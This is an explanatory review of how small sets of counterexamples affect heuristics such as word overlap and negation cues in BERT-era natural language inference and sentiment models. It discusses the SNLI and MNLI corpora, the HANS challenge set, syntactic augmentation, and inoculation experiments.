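# Small counterexample sets for breaking heuristics in natural language inference and text classification

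## Heuristics in language inference and what counts as a counterexample

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. Text classification is a simpler task in which a model labels a single text, such as a film review as positive or negative. Models trained on either task can reach high test scores with the help of a heuristic, a decision rule that gives the right label on most training examples but is not valid in general. From 2019 on, researchers tried to break such heuristics by adding a small number of counterexamples to the training data. A counterexample is a correctly labelled example on which the heuristic gives the wrong label. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results,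 and much of the disagreement stems from what the training data originally contained.

### How crowdworkers wrote the data

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large collection, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), built from photo captions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Each original caption thus became a premise with three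 hypotheses, one per label. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Four more annotators labelled each pair in a tenth of the corpus, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs.

Captions describe little besides visible scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs by 387 annotators, and 392,702 of the pairs are for training.

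Workers who must write three sentences per prompt have good reason to be quick. The easiest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to reuse the premise, and Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspect that many workers did that. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that in SNLI the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, against 0.2% of the others. The instructions also influenced what workers wrote. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailed hypotheses, and both ideas come from the instructions' example with the dogs.

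Most models that learned from these corpora did so in two stages. In pre-training, a large network learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, the Google model central to the early experiments, learned by filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence followed another in a document. In fine-tuning, the network trains further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as MNLI. Counterexamples are introduced at this stage. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this two-stage process the standard recipe in the field.

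### Three heuristics based on overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) names three rules that a model could learn from such data. All three predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, but they differ in how much structure the repeated words must have.

| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
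| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
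| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

The rules nest. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap.

These rules usually predict the right label on the MNLI training pairs they apply to. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. The 261 pairs overstate the evidence against lexical overlap, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shallow rule (a negation in the premise alone means contradiction)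 and still use overlap everywhere else. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", in a training set of nearly 400,000.

The 261 counterexample pairs are 0.07% of all MNLI training examples but about 11% of the examples where the overlap heuristic applies. Either figure can be called the counterexample share, so readers comparing experiments need to know which one is meant.

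### HANS and what BERT did on it

To test whether models follow these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning a test set that a model relying on a given heuristic must fail. It uses 30 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for nouns and verbs. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template.

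The design of HANS rules out some simple alternative explanations for a model's results. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so a model can't rely on knowing, for example, that books don't read students. When an example depends on the grammar of a particular verb, that verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. For a model trained on three labels, both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment.

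BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent where these heuristics give the right answer, but 16%, 4% and 16% where they give the wrong one. Chance is 50%, and a model that picked at random among the three MNLI labels would land on non-entailment two times in three, so 4% is far below guessing and is what a fairly consistent wrong rule produces. Three older architectures did as badly or worse in most of these cases.

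BERT's accuracy varied across the types of pair that the averages combine. It was 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", and about 50% when the hypothesis was a clause that the premise introduced with "if" or a similar word. It was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

The sentences are somewhat hard for people. Mechanical Turk participants averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 who missed simple control questions, leaving 95. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers' errors were spread evenly across the two labels, with 75% correct on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, while BERT's fell almost entirely on one label.

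HANS is less useful for identifying which of the three heuristics a model follows, because every pair that tests the subsequence or constituent heuristic also has full word overlap. BERT did worse on subsequence cases than on constituent cases, although constituents are a special kind of subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the particular subsequence templates may be harder, or that the model may follow a broad heuristic and make exceptions to it.

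The BERT result has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), a work on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT under ordinary training scores 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the same three kinds of non-entailed pair, averaged over three runs. Larger models have improved on this unevenly. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), an early GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, got 92–94% of the non-entailed lexical overlap cases right, but only 46–48% of the subsequence cases and 35–49% of the constituent cases. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested several large language models more broadly, including on all three overlap heuristics, and found that they still often relied on shortcuts.

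Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, note that developers of large language models almost never report natural language inference scores. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without fine-tuning on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. Results were poor when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better with even one. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

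### Cues in single words

Overlap heuristics compare two sentences, but many other heuristics don't need both. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it found the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always choosing the most common label. One reason is that negation is a quick way to write a hypothesis that is definitely false, so "no", "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

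The counterexamples here are pairs that contain a negation word but have a label other than contradiction, and they are scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that in one version of the MNLI training data, 1,521 of the 206,175 examples (0.7%) are entailed pairs with one of four negation words. Neutral pairs with negation words are also counterexamples, and standard models tend to do worst on them.

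Film reviews contain similar cues. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that the words a linear sentiment classifier weighted most heavily included "romantic", which counted towards a positive label, and "horror", which counted towards a negative one. Genre correlates with sentiment in that collection of reviews but doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked the film, so a glowing review of a horror film is a counterexample.

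Gururangan and colleagues warn against removing the examples that teach the cue. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, making it a new cue against contradiction. It would also discard correct examples. The problem is the proportions, and adding counterexamples changes those without losing any data.

### Four kinds of training example

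Lovering and colleagues use two features to describe what an added example changes. The target feature *t* determines the label, while the spurious feature *s* correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0) in an example *x*. In a two-label task, the label *y* is 1 exactly when *t*(*x*) = 1. The two features divide examples into four cells.

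For the overlap heuristic, *t* is "the premise entails the hypothesis" and *s* is "every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise". In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) examined 391,722 MNLI training pairs and found full overlap in 2,139 entailed, 69 neutral and 172 contradictory pairs. These counts fill in the cells where *s* is true, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The counts are close to those of McCoy and colleagues, but not identical.

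| Cell | *s* | *t* | Example | MNLI training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" / "The banker saw the actor" | 2,139 |
| Spurious only | 1 | 0 | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 241 |
| Target only | 0 | 1 | "Two dogs are running through a field" / "There are animals outdoors" | 128,402 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | "Two dogs are running through a field" / "The pets are sitting on a couch" | 260,940 |

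A counterexample to the overlap heuristic goes into the spurious-only cell. Lovering and colleagues measure the evidence against a spurious feature as that cell's share of the training set, |*D*<sub>s-only</sub>| / |*D*|, which is about 0.06% for MNLI. Adding another 241 such pairs would double the cell but make the training set only 0.06% larger. This is probably the clearest reason to think that a small augmentation set (examples added to an existing training set) could matter.

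Target-only examples can also be counterexamples if the model follows a two-sided rule, predicting entailment when there is overlap and non-entailment when there isn't. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) count both spurious-only and target-only examples, calling them "weak-only" and "strong-only". They point out that one kind is easier to get than the other. Templates can generate thousands of spurious-only pairs, whereas a person probably has to write an entailed pair without overlap. Most applied work has added only spurious-only examples. For overlap in MNLI that looks like the right choice, because crowdworkers had already written 128,402 target-only pairs.

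The table treats overlap as all or nothing. Williams and colleagues found that 30% of MNLI pairs share more than 37% of their words. If a model responds to the degree of overlap, pairs don't fall cleanly into the table's cells, and the evidence for and against the heuristic is harder to count.

### Where counterexamples come from

Of the three main ways researchers have made counterexamples, using templates takes the least effort, and the labels are reliable because the template determines them. But the sentences are short and similar, which became a problem when McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on HANS-like examples.

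Automatic grammatical transformation uses a program to change the structure of real sentences. Min and colleagues, for example, swapped subjects and objects in MNLI sentences. The vocabulary is as varied as the corpus, but nobody checks the output, so it can include nonsense such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", from "The carriage made a lot of noise". Labels can also be wrong, because a swapped sentence labeled as not entailed may still follow from the original. If the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer.

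The third way is to have people revise existing examples. Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to edit a review so that the opposite label would fit, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. The original review is the seed example and the edited one is a counterfactual revision. In one revision, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the wildest, and three stars became eight. Workers had no reason to change words like "horror", so a negative horror review became a positive one that still contained "horror", which makes it a counterexample to the genre cue. Revised reviews without a genre word are not counterexamples to that cue, so a set of revisions may contain few counterexamples to any particular heuristic.

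More recently, generative models have begun to do the editing, with a second model accepting or rejecting each result. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies edits of this sort that keep the label and change the spurious feature, the reverse of what Kaushik's workers did. Such an edit can accidentally change the correct answer while the example keeps its old label. In a simulation with a linear model and otherwise noiseless data, one such mistake among 1,000 training points reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples to zero. Regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, restored some tolerance for error.

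## The view that the model knows the grammar and must be shown to use it

BERT could fail on HANS because it lacks the grammatical information needed to tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", or because it has that information but doesn't use it when judging entailment. Min and colleagues built their augmentation sets to decide between these explanations, and concluded that for many constructions BERT has the information and needs little extra training data to use it. If they are right, a few hundred counterexamples can have a large effect because fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the grammar.

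### Two hypotheses and what they predict

The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis holds that pre-training left BERT without some of the necessary syntax. If so, fine-tuning would have to teach from scratch how each construction affects inference. Augmentation sets would have to be large, and learning one construction would help little with the others.

According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT extracts the syntax of a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples that show how syntax affects entailment. If so, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach BERT to use syntax, and accuracy should also rise on constructions that the augmentation set leaves out. This hypothesis and its alternative can both be true, each for a different part of the grammar.

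Transfer is the better test of the two predictions, because a model can learn to reject one sentence pattern from a few examples without knowing any grammar. Inoculation (further training on a few examples from a challenge set) raises the same worry.

Some evidence already suggested that BERT represents syntax. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested whether BERT scores a verb form higher when it agrees with its subject. BERT did very well throughout, even on nonsense sentences with randomly chosen content words. McCoy and colleagues point out that agreement requires at least distinguishing subject from object, yet the BERT model they fine-tuned on MNLI got the subject-object swaps wrong. They think fine-tuning is unlikely to have changed what the model could represent, because MNLI is so much smaller than BERT's pre-training data. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural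 Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) reached the same view and attributed the errors to MNLI, where a model rarely needs a sentence's full syntax to find the label.

*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) examines BERT's internal representations rather than its answers. It reports that the representation of a verb reflects the verb's subject more than it reflects another noun in the sentence.

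BERT's command of syntax has gaps, though. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) found that on meaningless sentences BERT fails at agreement when a phrase containing a misleading noun separates the subject from the verb. It relies mostly on the words closest to the verb. HANS tests a similar weakness with "The managers near the scientist shouted", which does not entail "The scientist shouted". The review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that researchers can recover syntactic information from BERT's representations of words, but that BERT is insensitive to malformed input. BERT may not use the information that researchers can extract from it.

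### How the augmentation sets were made

Min and colleagues searched MNLI, excluding its noisy telephone transcripts, for simple transitive sentences with one object and a verb other than "be" or "have". Neither the subject nor the object could be a personal pronoun. A program then either swapped the subject and object (inversion) or made the sentence passive (passivization), keeping the tense and adjusting the verb's ending where necessary.

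Each procedure had two versions. One kept the original premise and transformed the hypothesis. The other discarded the premise, put the original hypothesis in its place, and paired it with its own transformed version. In one MNLI pair, about paintings by El Greco, the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" entails the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". The procedures turn it into five new pairs:

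| Procedure | New premise | Relation | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Original premise | does not entail | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection |
| Inversion | Original hypothesis | does not entail | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection |
| Passivization | Original premise | entails | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection |
| Passivization | Original hypothesis | entails | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection |
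| Passivization | Original hypothesis | does not entail | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos |

Of these procedures, only inversion with the original hypothesis as the premise directly contradicts the overlap heuristic, because the two sentences share every word, apart from the verb's ending, and differ only in order. With the original premise, the overlap is partial because that premise has no form of "contain". Passivized hypotheses also overlap only partially with their premises, because they add "is" or "are" and "by".

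The sets contained 101, 405 or 1,215 examples, the last being the most that inversion with the original premise could supply. The largest size is only about 0.3% of MNLI's training set, but even 405 examples outnumber the 261 MNLI training pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted as contradicting the overlap heuristic.

Min and colleagues added each set to MNLI separately and fine-tuned the smaller standard version of BERT on the result, five times per set and 15 times for each size of the most successful kind. They compared these runs with 100 runs without augmentation from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). As a control, they also made sets by shuffling the words of both premise and hypothesis and assigning a random label. These sets would also have reduced BERT's reliance on word overlap if any scrambled text could do so.

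### What improved and what got worse

Inversion with the original hypothesis as premise worked best by a wide margin. BERT's average accuracy on HANS changed as follows:

| HANS cases | Correct answer | No augmentation | 101 examples | 405 examples | 1,215 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Lexical overlap | Entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
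| Subsequence | Not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence | Entailed | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent | Not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent | Entailed | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| All of HANS | Both | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

The rise from 28% to 73% on non-entailed overlap cases is too large to be due to chance. The 100 runs without augmentation ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best was well below the augmented average. The shuffled sets gave 26%, 19% and 35% at the three sizes, with no clear improvement. Inversion with the original premise gave only 7%, 40% and 44%, probably because its pairs overlap less and so contradict the heuristic less directly.

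Accuracy also improved on other constructions, although the procedure only swapped subjects and objects. It rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses, from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases, and from 45% to 81% on those with conjunctions. The Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts this transfer.

The unaugmented runs support the same hypothesis. All 100 began from identical pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. One got 66% of subject-object swaps right and another got none. Since the same pre-trained model can reach either accuracy after training on the same data, its failures on swaps are unlikely to be due to missing information.

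But BERT lost accuracy where the overlap heuristic is right, falling from 96% to 77% on entailed overlap cases and from 99% to 85% on entailed subsequence cases. That is why its accuracy on HANS as a whole rose by only about five points. Min and colleagues report the drop on entailed overlap cases, and take the similar accuracy on both labels as a sign that BERT no longer followed the heuristic. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that BERT now judged these pairs by their grammar.

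MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout, but this is weak reassurance because entailed pairs with full overlap make up only about 0.55% of MNLI's training data. If they are equally rare in its evaluation data, a 19-point drop in accuracy on these pairs would lower overall accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

### Grammar, word order or a readiness to reject

A model that only became more likely to answer "not entailed" would gain on one label and lose on the other, as BERT did. A model could also learn a new shallow rule, such as rejecting any hypothesis that puts the premise's words in a different order, which would fit every inverted pair. The ten types of overlap case in HANS help distinguish both possibilities from real use of grammar. In the table below, a hypothesis keeps the order if deleting words from the premise is enough to produce it, based on McCoy and colleagues' example for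 each type.

| Type of overlap case | Correct answer | Word order | No augmentation | 1,215 inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Not entailed | Changed | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Not entailed | Changed | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Not entailed | Changed | 33% | 83% |
| Conjunction | Not entailed | Changed | 45% | 81% |
| Passive | Not entailed | Kept | 1% | 13% |
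| Statement inside a relative clause | Entailed | Changed | 98% | 76% |
| Passive | Entailed | Changed | 100% | 67% |
| Prepositional phrase | Entailed | Kept | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause | Entailed | Kept | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction | Entailed | Kept | 83% | 66% |

The results on passives are the clearest sign of a word-order rule. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but the nouns and verb keep their order, and BERT still accepted 87% of such pairs. "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail "The tourists supported the authors", but the order changes, and BERT now rejected a third of these pairs, so it had become more likely to accept a wrong passive inference than a right one. With 405 inversions, it correctly rejected 29% of the non-entailed passives, up from 13%, and did no better or worse on the entailed ones.

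Word order also fits the rest of the table fairly well. All four non-entailed types with a changed order improved greatly, and the two entailed types with a changed order lost the most. It would also explain why results on subsequence and constituent cases changed so little, since their hypotheses are unbroken stretches of the premise.

But a strict word-order rule can't be the whole explanation. It would reject entailed and non-entailed pairs alike whenever the order changed, and BERT treated them differently. "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete", while "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Both premises contain a relative clause, and both hypotheses change the word order. Without augmentation, BERT accepted 98% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the non-entailed pairs. After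 augmentation with inversion, it accepted 76% and 17%, so the gap grew from 31 points to 59. This is the best evidence in the experiment that BERT used sentence structure, though a cruder cue may have helped, because "the judges saw" appears intact in its premise and "the banker called" does not.

A general tendency to predict non-entailment explains less, because it should have lowered accuracy on entailed constituent cases, but that accuracy hardly changed. Min and colleagues also trained BERT on passivized pairs that were all non-entailed. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases reached only 36–45%, so adding non-entailed examples is not enough to produce the main result.

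BERT's greater readiness to reject entailment explains much of the change in its results on subsequence cases. Its accuracy averaged over the two labels rose from 52% to 54%. Most of the improvement on non-entailed pairs came from two types, and the larger gain was on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. But BERT also began to reject similar-looking entailed pairs. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on pairs like "The artists avoided the actors that performed" with "The artists avoided the actors".

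### What the remaining failures say about the other hypothesis

Min and colleagues suggest that passives may be a case of Representational Inadequacy, meaning that pre-training may not have given BERT a strong enough representation of the passive for a small set of examples to teach it to use. Two results are consistent with this explanation. None of the 100 runs without augmentation got more than 4% of non-entailed passives right, whereas results on the other non-entailed overlap types varied widely. Adding 1,215 passivized pairs left accuracy on non-entailed passives at 1%.

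Neither result settles whether the model knows the grammar. A model that represents passives well would fail in the same way if it followed a word-order rule. The passivized pairs also go from an active premise to a passive hypothesis, the reverse of HANS. Min and colleagues suggest another reason these pairs helped so little. A word like "by" may have taught BERT to attend to word order only when such a marker is present.

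Chien and Kalita found that the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI with no added examples, got 30% of non-entailed passives right, compared with 4% for the smaller version. This suggests that the smaller model lacks something. But their smaller BERT also got 73% of subject-object swaps right, more than any of the 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen. Their training set-up evidently differed, so it is risky to compare single figures across these experiments.

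The constituent cases depend on the meanings of particular words. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail "The artists saw the authors" because of what "probably" means, and other cases depend on "if", "unless", "or" and "said". Swapping subjects and objects provides no information about these words, so the lack of improvement on the constituent cases is hardly evidence that BERT's syntax is deficient.

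### One draw of each set, and labels that err in one direction

Min and colleagues drew each augmentation set only once. Their 15 runs show how much results vary with the classifier's starting weights and the order of examples, but not with which sentences were drawn. Some differences between set sizes may come from that draw. For instance, accuracy on non-entailed passives fell from 29% to 13% when the set grew from 405 to 1,215 sentences, and there is no obvious reason why more inversions should cause that.

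The wrong labels in the inversion sets, such as those on pairs with "met", could also matter more than one would expect from the steady MNLI score. The program marked every inverted sentence as not entailed, so each wrong label trained BERT to reject a valid inference. Min and colleagues did not measure how many labels were wrong or how they affected results on the entailed HANS cases.

Noisy labels can harm a model without lowering its score on the original test. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) added 47,955 generated sentence pairs to SNLI, in the style of four MNLI genres and with unreliable generated labels. A very small BERT-like model trained on the result still scored 78% on the SNLI test, but its MNLI score fell from 54% to 46%. A set of at most 1,215 examples should do far less damage, but an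 unchanged score on the original test doesn't rule it out.

### Adding passives to the inversions

Min and colleagues also combined the inversion and passivization sets and discarded half of the examples at random. With the hypothesis as premise, roughly a quarter of the combined set should be entailed pairs such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection". These pairs change the order of the nouns but preserve the meaning, so they are counterexamples to the word-order rule that inversion alone encourages.

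The combined set of 405 kept much more of BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs:

| HANS cases | Correct answer | 405 inversions | 405 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Not entailed | 71% | 64% |
| Lexical overlap | Entailed | 77% | 92% |
| Subsequence | Not entailed | 25% | 13% |
| Subsequence | Entailed | 84% | 96% |
| Constituent | Not entailed | 23% | 26% |
| Constituent | Entailed | 97% | 98% |
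| All of HANS | Both | 63% | 65% |

Min and colleagues rank inversion alone above the combination, which is right if the aim is to get non-entailed overlap cases correct. Counting both labels, the combination did better, averaging 78% on overlap cases against 74% for inversion. Its lead across all of HANS is small and is based on five runs for one set and 15 for the other. Still, the combined set contained only about half as many inversions, and it lost four points on entailed overlap cases while inversion alone lost 19. It would be sensible for new sets of this kind to include entailed pairs that resemble the counterexamples.

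### Later models and other ways to make the connection

Subject-object swaps also help RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's basic design and more pre-training, but they again lower accuracy on entailed pairs. Adding swaps made by Min and colleagues' method to SNLI, at about 2% of its size, raises RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 30.5% to 39.2% and lowers its accuracy on entailed pairs from 99.0% to 95.8%. With swaps from a text generator that handles a wider range of sentences, accuracy is 59.7% on non-entailed pairs and 81.3% on entailed ones.

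If BERT already has the relevant knowledge, methods that add no counterexamples should also be able to get the model to use it. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) attached a list of who did what to whom to each training sentence. For "Someone takes the drink, then holds it", the list gives each verb with its agent and object. The model became more robust on HANS even though the test sentences had no such lists. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis, but hundreds of thousands of annotated sentences could also teach a model some grammar that it lacked.

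The same work complicates the idea that biased fine-tuning data cause the problem. Moosavi and colleagues fine-tuned models on SWAG, a task of choosing what happens next, where word overlap is almost useless for finding the answer. The models still tended to choose absurd endings that reused the premise's words, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". A model can therefore rely on overlap even when its training data don't reward it. It may be enough that the data never penalise it, which would still fit the view that the model knows the grammar but hasn't learned to use it for the task.

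Other methods change how much each existing training example counts. Product of experts, for example, trains the main model together with a weaker model that captures the heuristic, so the main model learns little from examples the heuristic already solves. In *UNMASK*, this raised BERT's accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pair from 10%, 1% and 5% to 54%, 15% and 29%, while accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at roughly 95% or better. BERT can evidently improve on subsequence and constituent cases without seeing new examples of them or losing a fifth of the valid overlap inferences.

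Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested a related idea on newer models. They looked for the parts of a model that link a word such as "who" to the place in the sentence where it belongs, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", by copying internal activity from one sentence into the processing of a nearly identical one and checking whether the predicted next word changed. A few attention heads, the components that move information between words, were responsible for much of this linking across seven constructions. Strengthening those heads made models more accurate at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. This suggests that models can have grammatical mechanisms that they underuse, although judging acceptability is a different task from judging entailment.

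## The view that a small set fixes only what it contains

A model that improves after training on a few hundred counterexamples may have learned only to handle examples like those. On this view, a small augmentation set repairs one failure, and the model keeps using its heuristics everywhere else. Support comes from experiments in which a model passed one test and failed a closely related one, and from the argument that a training corpus contains far more misleading cues than anyone could target one by one. Min and colleagues found that subject-object swaps also helped with relative clauses and conjunctions, which counts against the view. How strongly it does so depends on how typical that transfer is.

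### Inoculation and its three outcomes

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a model fails on a challenge set because its original training data lacks the relevant examples or because it cannot learn them. To find out, they continued training a trained model on a small sample from the challenge set. They stopped once accuracy on the original task's development data had not improved for five passes, then tested the model on both the original task and the challenge set.

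If the model now does well on both, the original data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness lies in the model. If the score on the original task falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because the challenge set has a different mix of labels or cues of its own. (The technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shares the name but is different: it elicits a trait during training in order to suppress it later.)

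Liu and colleagues used two older architectures trained on MNLI without BERT-style pre-training. ESIM processes words in order, while the decomposable attention model ignores word order. The challenge sets were five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues published in 2018.

| Stress test | What is different | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The hypothesis ends with "and true is true" | Both models soon closed the gap and stayed accurate on MNLI |
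| Negation | The hypothesis ends with "and false is not true" | Both models soon closed the gap and stayed accurate on MNLI |
| Spelling errors | A word has a typing error, such as "ordets" | Little gain, no loss on MNLI |
| Length mismatch | The premise ends with "and true is true" five times | Little gain, no loss on MNLI |
| Numerical reasoning | The pairs contain quantities to compare | Both models closed the gap but lost accuracy on MNLI |

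On the word overlap and negation tests, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data, to close over 90% of the difference between its challenge and original scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that these tests exposed gaps in MNLI that were easy to fill.

That seems right, but it leaves open what the models learned. Every pair in the word overlap test includes the added phrase "and true is true", so a model could pass by learning to ignore it. McCoy and colleagues also note that the phrase lowers the overlap between the two sentences. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can correctly classify pairs like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

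A small set of examples with spelling errors didn't fix even the model's trouble with spelling errors. A version of ESIM that also took individual characters as input did no better. The length result is less informative, because ESIM's accuracy was only 2.5 points lower on that test to begin with.

### Numerical reasoning without numbers

ESIM closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, and the decomposable attention model did so with 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three rules, applied in order, correctly label 82% of the test's 7,596 examples without comparing any numbers.

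| Rule | Answer | Examples covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has "more than" or "less than" | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis has one of these phrases | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise has one of them | Entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

This is good evidence that a model can pass a challenge set by learning regularities peculiar to it. It doesn't prove that these models did so, because Liu and colleagues didn't check which rules the models followed. But rules like these would also explain the loss on MNLI, where "more than" in a hypothesis is presumably a much weaker clue to the label.

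A similar result appeared in reading comprehension, where one challenge set adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training one model on 400 of these examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and challenge sets, but lowered its score on the original set. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

Inoculation also needs a reasonable balance of labels. The antonym stress test contains only contradictions, so a model could pass it by always answering "contradiction".

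### Changing one thing between training and test

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether a successfully inoculated model has learned the phenomenon or only the dataset. They replaced parts of MNLI sentences with slots and had crowdworkers fill them, producing many thousands of sentence pairs. They could then train BERT on one kind of pair and test it on another that differed in a single respect.

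One set of pairs required comparing numbers, such as recognizing that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got 40% of these pairs right. After further training on about 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned the task, though its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points as the set grew.

Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49, keeping the sentence templates the same in training and testing. BERT did much better on new examples in that range than on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, where its accuracy levelled off below 70% even with 20,000 training examples. They suspect that BERT mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs. If so, ordinary inoculation would have led to the wrong conclusion, because the first test used the same range of numbers as the training data.

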